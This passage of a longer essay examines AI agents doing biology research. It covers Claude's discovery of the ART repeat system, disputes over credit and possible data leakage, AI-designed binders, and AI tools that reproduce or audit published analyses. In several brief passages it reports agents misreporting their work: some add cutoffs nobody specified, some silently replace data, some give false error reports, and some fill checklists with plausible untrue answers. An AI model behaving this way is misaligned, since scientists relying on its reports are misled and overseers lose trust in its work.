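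The team gave the agents one instruction, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) reports that one agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. They collected about 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters and scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work alongside these enzymes. After 949 sessions and 21.5 hours, which the announcement rounded to 950 agents and 21 hours, they had filed 19 reports for people to read.

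An agent found the pattern during a side investigation, while reading the DNA next to an unusual enzyme's gene. It wrote that it could see a repeat "by eye". Before reporting the find, it worked out how many copies there were, checked whether any known system looked similar and ran a literature search. The enzyme was already known. Its gene sat beside a partner gene and a row of evenly spaced repeats, in units of about 200 DNA letters. Anthropic named the combination ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes.

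The layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that researchers turned into a gene-editing tool. A CRISPR array stores short sequences that guide an enzyme to matching DNA. According to Constantin, ART arrays contain 3 to 21 copies of a short repeat and lack the *cas* genes found near CRISPR arrays. Anthropic's scientists found that the array produces distinct short RNAs. In published data from a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the array accounted for up to 8% of all phage RNA a quarter of an hour into the infection.

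There is little reason to doubt that the pattern exists. Unlike a gene signature, it does not depend on a test score that leakage could inflate, and anyone with the sequences can look for the repeats. But the repeats alone don't show that the phage uses the array. In random DNA, a particular stretch of 20 letters would recur at a given position only about once in 4²⁰ cases, or once in a trillion, but copying errors and other processes duplicate pieces of real DNA all the time, and many repeats have no known function. The abundant RNA is better evidence that the phage uses the array, though it does not show how.

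### From a pattern to a function

The biologist Lucas Harrington objected that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed this view. Anthropic has not shown that the ART enzyme is active or that it acts on the RNAs from the array, and no one knows what the system does for the phage.

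The history of CRISPR supports Harrington. Japanese researchers described its repeats in 1987, but an experiment showed that they help bacteria resist phages only in 2007, and researchers turned the system into a programmable tool for cutting DNA only in 2012. MIT's *An ancient RNA-guided system could simplify delivery of gene editing therapies* describes a more recent example, TIGR-Tas, which the CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang's team found by searching for relatives of a part of the Cas9 protein. TIGR-Tas also has an array of repeats, but Zhang's team showed that its RNAs guide proteins to DNA, evidence that is still missing for ART.

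The early history of CRISPR also supports Anthropic's case, since researchers had to notice the repeats before they could study their function. Zhang, who read the ART preprint before the announcement, called the finding "genuinely intriguing" and said it merited further work. The MIT Technology Review article accepted that narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few worth studying is legitimate science, and notable for a general-purpose chatbot, but did not consider it a discovery. The two sides mostly agree about what the agents found, but disagree about whether finding a structure whose purpose is unknown counts as a discovery.

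Anthropic's accounts of the human contribution also differ. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), the announcement said the scientists only wrote the first prompt and did the laboratory work. But the technical report describes a second phase after the search, in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). Claude seems to have run the search without help, but it and the scientists together made the case that the result mattered.

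### Had someone already found it?

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the New York Times that he first came across the enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022 and that his team had already known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published any of this, but its members regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. Mestre later told CNN that drafts of his dissertation were in his private Claude account and that Anthropic had made "essentially the same finding".

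Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. It also said it knew of no published work describing ART. Mestre has since stopped using Claude. He told CNN that he was not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and could not show that it had. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

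No public evidence contradicts Anthropic's denial, but outsiders can't confirm it because they can't inspect the training data. The best evidence that the agent found the repeats itself comes from its session transcripts. Yoon and colleagues report that these show Claude recognising the repeats while it examined the DNA, and they link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated sequences. A model that can detect repeats could find one without Mestre's drafts. But the transcripts can't show whether something in its training had made the agent more likely to look there or to consider the repeats important.

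Specialists also had some knowledge of these systems. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". Amodei acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a system that was similar in some ways. The agent's literature search could not have found unpublished results like Mestre's, so it could not show that nobody had already made the finding.

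Whether information about the pattern leaked to Claude matters more for judging its ability than whether the pattern was new. If Mestre's team saw the pattern first and nothing reached Claude, the agents independently repeated an expert team's observation. Anthropic would lose its claim to be first, but the evidence of the system's ability would be just as strong, and the pattern would be more credible because a second team had observed it. If the drafts did reach Claude, the result would be very little evidence that it can notice something new.

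An outside auditor could search the training data for Mestre's nickname and for passages from his drafts. Another test would be to give the same task to a model whose training ended before his team began sharing its results, although an older model might fail simply because it is less capable. Mestre could also publish his dated drafts so that others could compare the two findings.

### Proteins designed by Claude

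Anthropic has also announced that Claude designed working binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude chose where on each target to bind, ran existing design programs and screened the results, with up to 12,500 hours of computing time across Nvidia H100 chips in a 48-hour session. The testing company Adaptyv measured designs in its automated laboratory, and the two companies released the sequences and experimental data so others can check the results or repeat the tests.

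For work of this kind, a success rate says more than a single success, because it includes the failures. Suppose each design has a 10% chance of binding, independently of the others. A laboratory then needs to test 29 of them to have a 95% chance of at least one binder:

1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95

That is a practical number for a modern laboratory. But an average can hide large differences between targets. If five targets had equal numbers of designs, a rate of 34% on one easy target and 4% on each of the other four would also average 10%. At a 4% rate, the laboratory would need 74 designs.

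Specialised programs are a natural baseline. In 2023, Watson and colleagues reported that 19% of the binders they designed with RFdiffusion for five targets worked. In 2025, Pacesa and colleagues reported an average of about 46% for another program, BindCraft. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the targets and the standards for counting a protein as a binder differed. To find out what Claude added, researchers would have to test designs from the specialised programs alone, for the same targets and with the same number of attempts.

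It is easier to show that a designed protein is new than that a hypothesis is, because anyone can compare the protein's sequence with known ones. Leakage is still possible if the target already has many published binders, since the model may be reproducing a known one with small changes. A drug must also do more than bind its target: it must have the right effect, avoid affecting other proteins and be safe.

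### Counting every hypothesis

All of these discoveries would be easier to judge if the reports included a count of everything the system tried. If a laboratory tests 50 worthless suggestions, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false success is 92%. Readers can't tell from a report that describes only the success whether the laboratory ran one test or 50.

A single count is not enough, because ideas drop out at several stages. Anthropic's agents scored 3,564 candidate families and filed 19 reports, and the company announced one finding, ART. Dividing one by 3,564 would understate Claude's success rate, because most of those families were candidates for the search to sort through, not failed hypotheses. The 19 reports are a better denominator. If experiments showed that 15 of them described working biological systems, ART would be a typical product of a good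 method. If the other 18 came to nothing, ART would still be a real discovery, but a lucky one.

The number of research questions that scientists gave the co-scientist is unknown. Google let scientists at a range of institutions try the system, and the tail hypothesis became famous because it matched Penadés's unpublished answer. One match would be impressive if five scientists had tested the system this way, but not if 200 had. A company could settle this by registering each question, the system's ranked answers and the planned test before anyone does the experiment, then publishing all the outcomes.

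Most of these outputs are, in Burger's terms, ideas to test rather than data, so a wrong one should do little harm. But a later AI scientist would also learn from the published record. If that record contains the tail hypothesis, ripasudil and ART but none of the suggestions that failed, a system trained on it will have little basis for estimating how often its own ideas will be wrong.

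## Could AI find and correct these errors instead?

People found nearly all the errors described so far by redoing someone else's work, which is slow and brings little credit. Baggerly and Coombes had to reconstruct the Duke team's methods from figures and gene lists. An AI system that can redo an analysis in hours could check thousands of papers, including ordinary ones that nobody has reason to suspect. Each attempt cost an average of $43 in the benchmark by Koch and colleagues, so trying each of the 648 papers on Kapoor and Narayanan's list of leakage once would cost about $28,000.

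The literature that contains these errors also includes explanations of how to find them. A language model trained on it has probably learned from Simon's warnings about gene selection and the critiques of the Duke signatures, and could apply both to every other paper. AI agents have begun to do some of this. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports that they are proving good at finding faults in decades-old papers and in reference databases. Correcting a database is especially valuable because every later analysis that uses it benefits.

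### A robot that tests published claims

Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues used Eve, a robotic laboratory system originally built to look for new drugs, to check the literature on breast cancer (*Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*, 2022). Text-mining software went through 12,260 papers and extracted about 36,000 statements that a drug changes the activity of a gene. The researchers narrowed these to 74, favouring genes known to matter in breast cancer and compounds that people take as cancer drugs or dietary supplements.

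Two teams tested the statements with Eve in the same laboratory, months apart and with slightly different protocols. They treated two breast cancer cell lines, MCF7 and MDA-MB-231, and measured the activity of the relevant gene. Roper and colleagues call a statement "repeatable" if one team found a statistically significant change in one cell line, in either direction. A statement is "reproducible" if the change also matched the direction reported in the paper, in the cell line the paper used. It is "robust" if the change matched that direction in a different cell line, which suggests a more general effect.

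| Result | Statements, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Repeatable: a significant change in either direction | 43 |
| Reproducible: same direction, same cell line | 6 |
| Robust: the paper used MCF7, and Eve confirmed it in MDA-MB-231 | 4 |
| Robust: the paper used neither cell line | 12 |

The last three rows add up to 22, or 30% of the statements tested. One statement, about the cancer drug vorinostat, appears in two of the rows, so 21 different statements passed.

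Even this figure may be too high. Two teams and two cell lines gave each statement up to four chances to produce a significant result, so chance alone could make up to 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% of the statements, or about 14 of the 74, count as "repeatable". The directions of the changes are also worrying. Among the 43 statements with a significant change, 21 matched the paper, at least 13 went the opposite way, and the rest were mixed or hard to classify. If the papers contained no information about direction, a split at least as favourable as 21 to 13 would still occur about 12% of the time. Human readers could not find four of the 43 statements in the source papers, because the software had misread the text.

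A failure in Eve's tests doesn't prove a paper wrong either. Cells with the same name can differ between laboratories, and some of the original experiments measured a protein where Eve measured RNA. But the tests can be cheap. Roper and colleagues estimated that they could test the remaining statements in five years for about $10 million, or $278 per statement. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology spent $52,574 per completed paper, but it repeated each paper's main experiments, whereas Eve checked only one simple kind of claim.

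### Rerunning published analyses

An AI agent doesn't need a laboratory to reproduce a computation. The CORE-Bench benchmark gives an agent the code and data from a published paper, and the agent must install the software, run the analysis and answer questions about the results. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 36% of the tasks in the hardest version and GPT-5 solved 27%. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version, 16 of them from medical science. Part of the improvement came from better software around the models. GPT-5.4 solved 51% of the tasks with the software used for the 2025 scores and 95% with newer software.

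CORE-Bench's papers are unusually easy to reproduce. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that they come from Code Ocean, which hosts ready-to-run research code, so the benchmark favours projects that already work. Three newer benchmarks are harder. In *ClaroAI-Bench*, the agent has to find the data and code for biomedical papers itself. *RECLAIM* (2026) uses machine-learning papers, some of which have no code. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) has 93 tasks in 12 research areas. Each task requires the agent to turn a published claim into a working analysis and check the result.

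| Benchmark | What the agent works with | Best rate of full reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, corrected | Code and data known to run | 100% |
| *ClaroAI-Bench* | Biomedical papers, whose data and code it must find | 61% (20 of 33) |
| *RECLAIM* | Machine-learning papers with code, data and trained model | 41% |
| *RECLAIM* | Machine-learning papers without code | 15% |
| *PAPERBENCHX* | Claims from 12 research areas | 14% |

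The benchmarks tested different agents, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but *RECLAIM* makes the comparison within one benchmark. The rate for its strongest agent overall fell from 41% to 12% when there was no code. In *ClaroAI-Bench*, scores for reproducing results were 2.9 times as high for papers with accessible data and code as for papers with restrictions.

Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 failures on CORE-Bench. The agent calculated the wrong thing in 18 of them. It ran out of time in 17, usually while trying one failed repair after another, and in 13 it gave up or could not install the software. In repeated runs, the agents succeeded 93% of the time but estimated their chance of success at 32% on average. Their confidence also did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so a scientist could not use it to decide which reproductions to double-check.

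Agents can fail more subtly in biology. *OmicsBench* (2026), which tests agents on long bioinformatics tasks, reports that some agents added their own cutoffs to the one the task specified. Their gene lists then left out some correct genes and included some wrong ones. An agent that did this while checking a sound paper would wrongly report that the result had failed to reproduce.

*Omics data discovery agents* (Hutton and Meyer, 2026) gives an example of how a careful comparison avoids false alarms. Its AI agents recalculated protein or RNA amounts from the raw data of five published omics studies, and the results correlated at 0.85 to 0.997 with the published values. In one study, the published data gave 56 proteins that differed between two groups of cells. The new analysis gave 39, of which 29 were on the original list. The other 27 original proteins had fallen below a cutoff for size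 or significance, but the sizes of the differences agreed well across 7,485 genes, and all 29 shared proteins differed in the same direction in both analyses. Simply counting the shared proteins would have missed this agreement and suggested that nearly half of the original findings had failed.

Each of the five reanalyses needed some human help, such as replacing an old version of a program. Five studies are also too few to estimate a success rate.

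### Finding errors by reading

Reading a paper takes less work than rerunning its analysis, and it is the only option when the data are gone. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers containing 91 errors that their authors had acknowledged. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of the problems it reported matched a known error. Most of the biology errors in SPOT are duplicated images, and o3 found no duplicated images in the benchmark, even in four attempts.

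Newer systems do far better on some kinds of error. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on the 29 faulty equations and proofs in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them with a single request. A system that divides each paper into parts and spends longest on the hardest ones found 26. These scores are not directly comparable with o3's, because the team counted matches less strictly, and the test included no biology papers.

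In economics, *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the best model's detection rate for errors in policy studies rose from about 30% to 99% in 18 months. The closest evidence for biology comes from medicine, where GPT and Claude models caught many more errors in medical studies than human researchers did, according to Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*.

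A high detection rate is of little use if most of the alarms are false. In November 2026, an audit of astrophysics papers using Claude Opus 5.5 reported 872 major errors, most of them uncorrected. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that the audit had examined only 659 papers in detail and that many of the reported errors were mistakes by the AI. Specialists had to spend time correcting these mistakes. A computational astrophysicist who checked the first entry on the list, for example, found no error, only a perhaps generous description of the evidence.

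SPOT also leaves out errors that a reader could detect only with outside data or code, such as the reversed labels in the Duke files and the false microbe counts. A perfect score on SPOT would therefore not show that a system could have caught either error.

### Why rerunning the tumour microbe code would not have helped

If an agent had rerun the tumour microbe team's code on the team's data, it would have reproduced the paper's results. The code would have given the same artificial value to the same adrenal cancers, and the models would have reached the same accuracy. On a benchmark like CORE-Bench, this would count as a success.

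An agent could have exposed the normalisation error by looking up the raw counts of the microbes that each model relied on most. A column of zeros, like the crustacean virus's counts in the adrenal tumours, can't distinguish one cancer from another. If the same column can distinguish them after normalisation, the processing must have added the information.

Such a warning calls for an explanation but does not prove an error, since Austin and Korem showed that a standard transformation can make zeros informative. The warning also would not reveal the human DNA that the original analysis counted as bacterial, because that mistake was already in the raw counts. An agent would have to match the original sequencing reads again to find it, as Gihawi and colleagues did.

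### Checks that a system could apply

Developers could also require an AI scientist to check its own work with the model info sheet, a form that Kapoor and Narayanan designed. To answer its 21 questions, researchers must argue that the test data did not influence training, that every feature is legitimate, and that the test set represents the cases the claim is about. Most papers in the field include none of these arguments. When Kapoor and Narayanan tried the sheet on the four faulty civil war papers, they concluded that it would have exposed the leakage in each.

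The sheet works best against faults visible in the study's design, such as choosing genes from all patients or putting one person's samples on both sides of a split. It can miss faults that the person filling it in doesn't know about, such as reversed labels in a downloaded file or an unrecorded batch effect. It covers only leakage, so a study with a weak baseline could also pass. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that false answers may reassure reviewers, and that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data. This is a particular concern with language models, which can write 21 plausible answers, true or not.

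Shuffling the labels tests the analysis procedure. The system randomly reassigns the diagnoses, which removes any real link with the measurements, and repeats the whole analysis. A sound procedure should then score no better than guessing. The procedure behind the noise signature would still score about 93%, because it can find ten genes that seem to predict any set of labels. The test can also reveal post-hoc selection if the system repeats the entire search on the shuffled data, not just the winning analysis.

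If a study has 20 recordings from each person, the system must shuffle the labels by person, so that all 20 get the same new label. A model that recognises people will then still score well, which exposes the leak. If the system shuffles the label of each recording separately, recognising the person no longer helps and the leak goes unnoticed.

Shuffling misses batch effects for a similar reason. Suppose a laboratory ran every healthy sample on Monday and every cancer sample on Tuesday. After shuffling, about half of each group comes from each day, so the day no longer predicts the label. The score falls to 50% and the analysis passes, even though its original result came entirely from the machine drifting between the two days. The test also misses reversed labels and most illegitimate features, such as a prescription for the disease the model is meant to detect.

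A quicker version leaves the model's predictions unchanged and shuffles only the labels used to score them. This shows whether a score beats chance, but a leaky score also beats chance. *bioLeak*, a software package for such checks, therefore treats the result as one clue among several. It also tests whether batches line up with the outcome, searches for near-duplicate samples and flags any feature that predicts the outcome suspiciously well on its own. In one example, a feature calculated from the labels raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.92 even though the data were split correctly.

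A complete log of every analysis catches discarded attempts, changes of outcome and data that an agent replaced without saying so, all of which the other two checks can easily miss. Luo and colleagues found that giving an AI auditor logs and code raised its accuracy from 51% to 74%. *Autonomous AI research agents in pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma immunology* recommends recording software and data versions, prompts, settings, errors, retries and human interventions. It also recommends fixing the number of runs in advance and reporting all of them.

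*Verifiable Agentic Science on Public Infrastructure* (Baker, Cain and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents working on a scientist's own computer leave no record that outsiders can verify, and argues for running them on public systems. Large-scale logging seems feasible. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from.

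But a log can accurately record a bad analysis. If the samples were confounded before the agent received them, or the downloaded table contained artificial values, the conclusion will be wrong even though every log entry is accurate.

### What limits correction

Running several AI auditors would help less if they share blind spots. Suppose one auditor misses 20% of errors. Three auditors that make mistakes independently would together miss only 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if half of the missed errors are of a kind the underlying model never recognises, any number of copies of it will still miss at least 10% of all errors. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, summarises one team's experience in a protein-design competition, where a separate reviewing agent helped but did not guarantee correct work because the agents shared assumptions. An AI scientist that had learned from published code to choose genes before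 cross-validating might not flag the same error in another system's work.

Having people work with AI does not guarantee that errors will be found. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared the three kinds of team at checking social-science papers. AI-led teams reproduced 37% of the results, fewer than the other teams did. AI-assisted teams did no better than human-only teams, and AI assistance was associated with finding fewer major errors. Newer models would probably do better, but some of that gain could be lost if people check less carefully when they have AI assistance.

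Many old papers are beyond the reach of any auditor because their data have disappeared. Hutton and Meyer cite a finding that the odds of a dataset still being available fall by 17% a year. If 80% of datasets are available at publication, the odds are 4 to 1. After ten years they are

4 × 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.62 to 1

so only about 38% of the datasets would remain. Missing code causes similar trouble. The New York Times (2026) reports that when researchers in a large US replication project had to write their own code for published data, they got exactly the same results less than half of the time.

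Even a perfect reanalysis can't show that a biological finding is true. The data may come from one unusual batch of cells, and checking that requires a new experiment. Eve's $278 cost is for a standard measurement on cells that laboratories can buy. An experiment on mice or a trial in patients costs far more, and faster software does little to speed up either.

Someone also has to want the results checked. Roper and colleagues note that replications are hard to fund and publish, and that scientists can react badly when others doubt their results. They argue that automation avoids these disincentives, and agents seem less reluctant to admit mistakes. In the first laboratory of the 936-agent experiment, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. But people still decide what the agents work on. A company that sells an AI scientist gains more from announcing a new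 drug candidate than from showing that an old one doesn't work. A correction also changes little until a journal or database acts on it. *Nature* took almost a year to retract the tumour microbe paper after critics had published the evidence against it.
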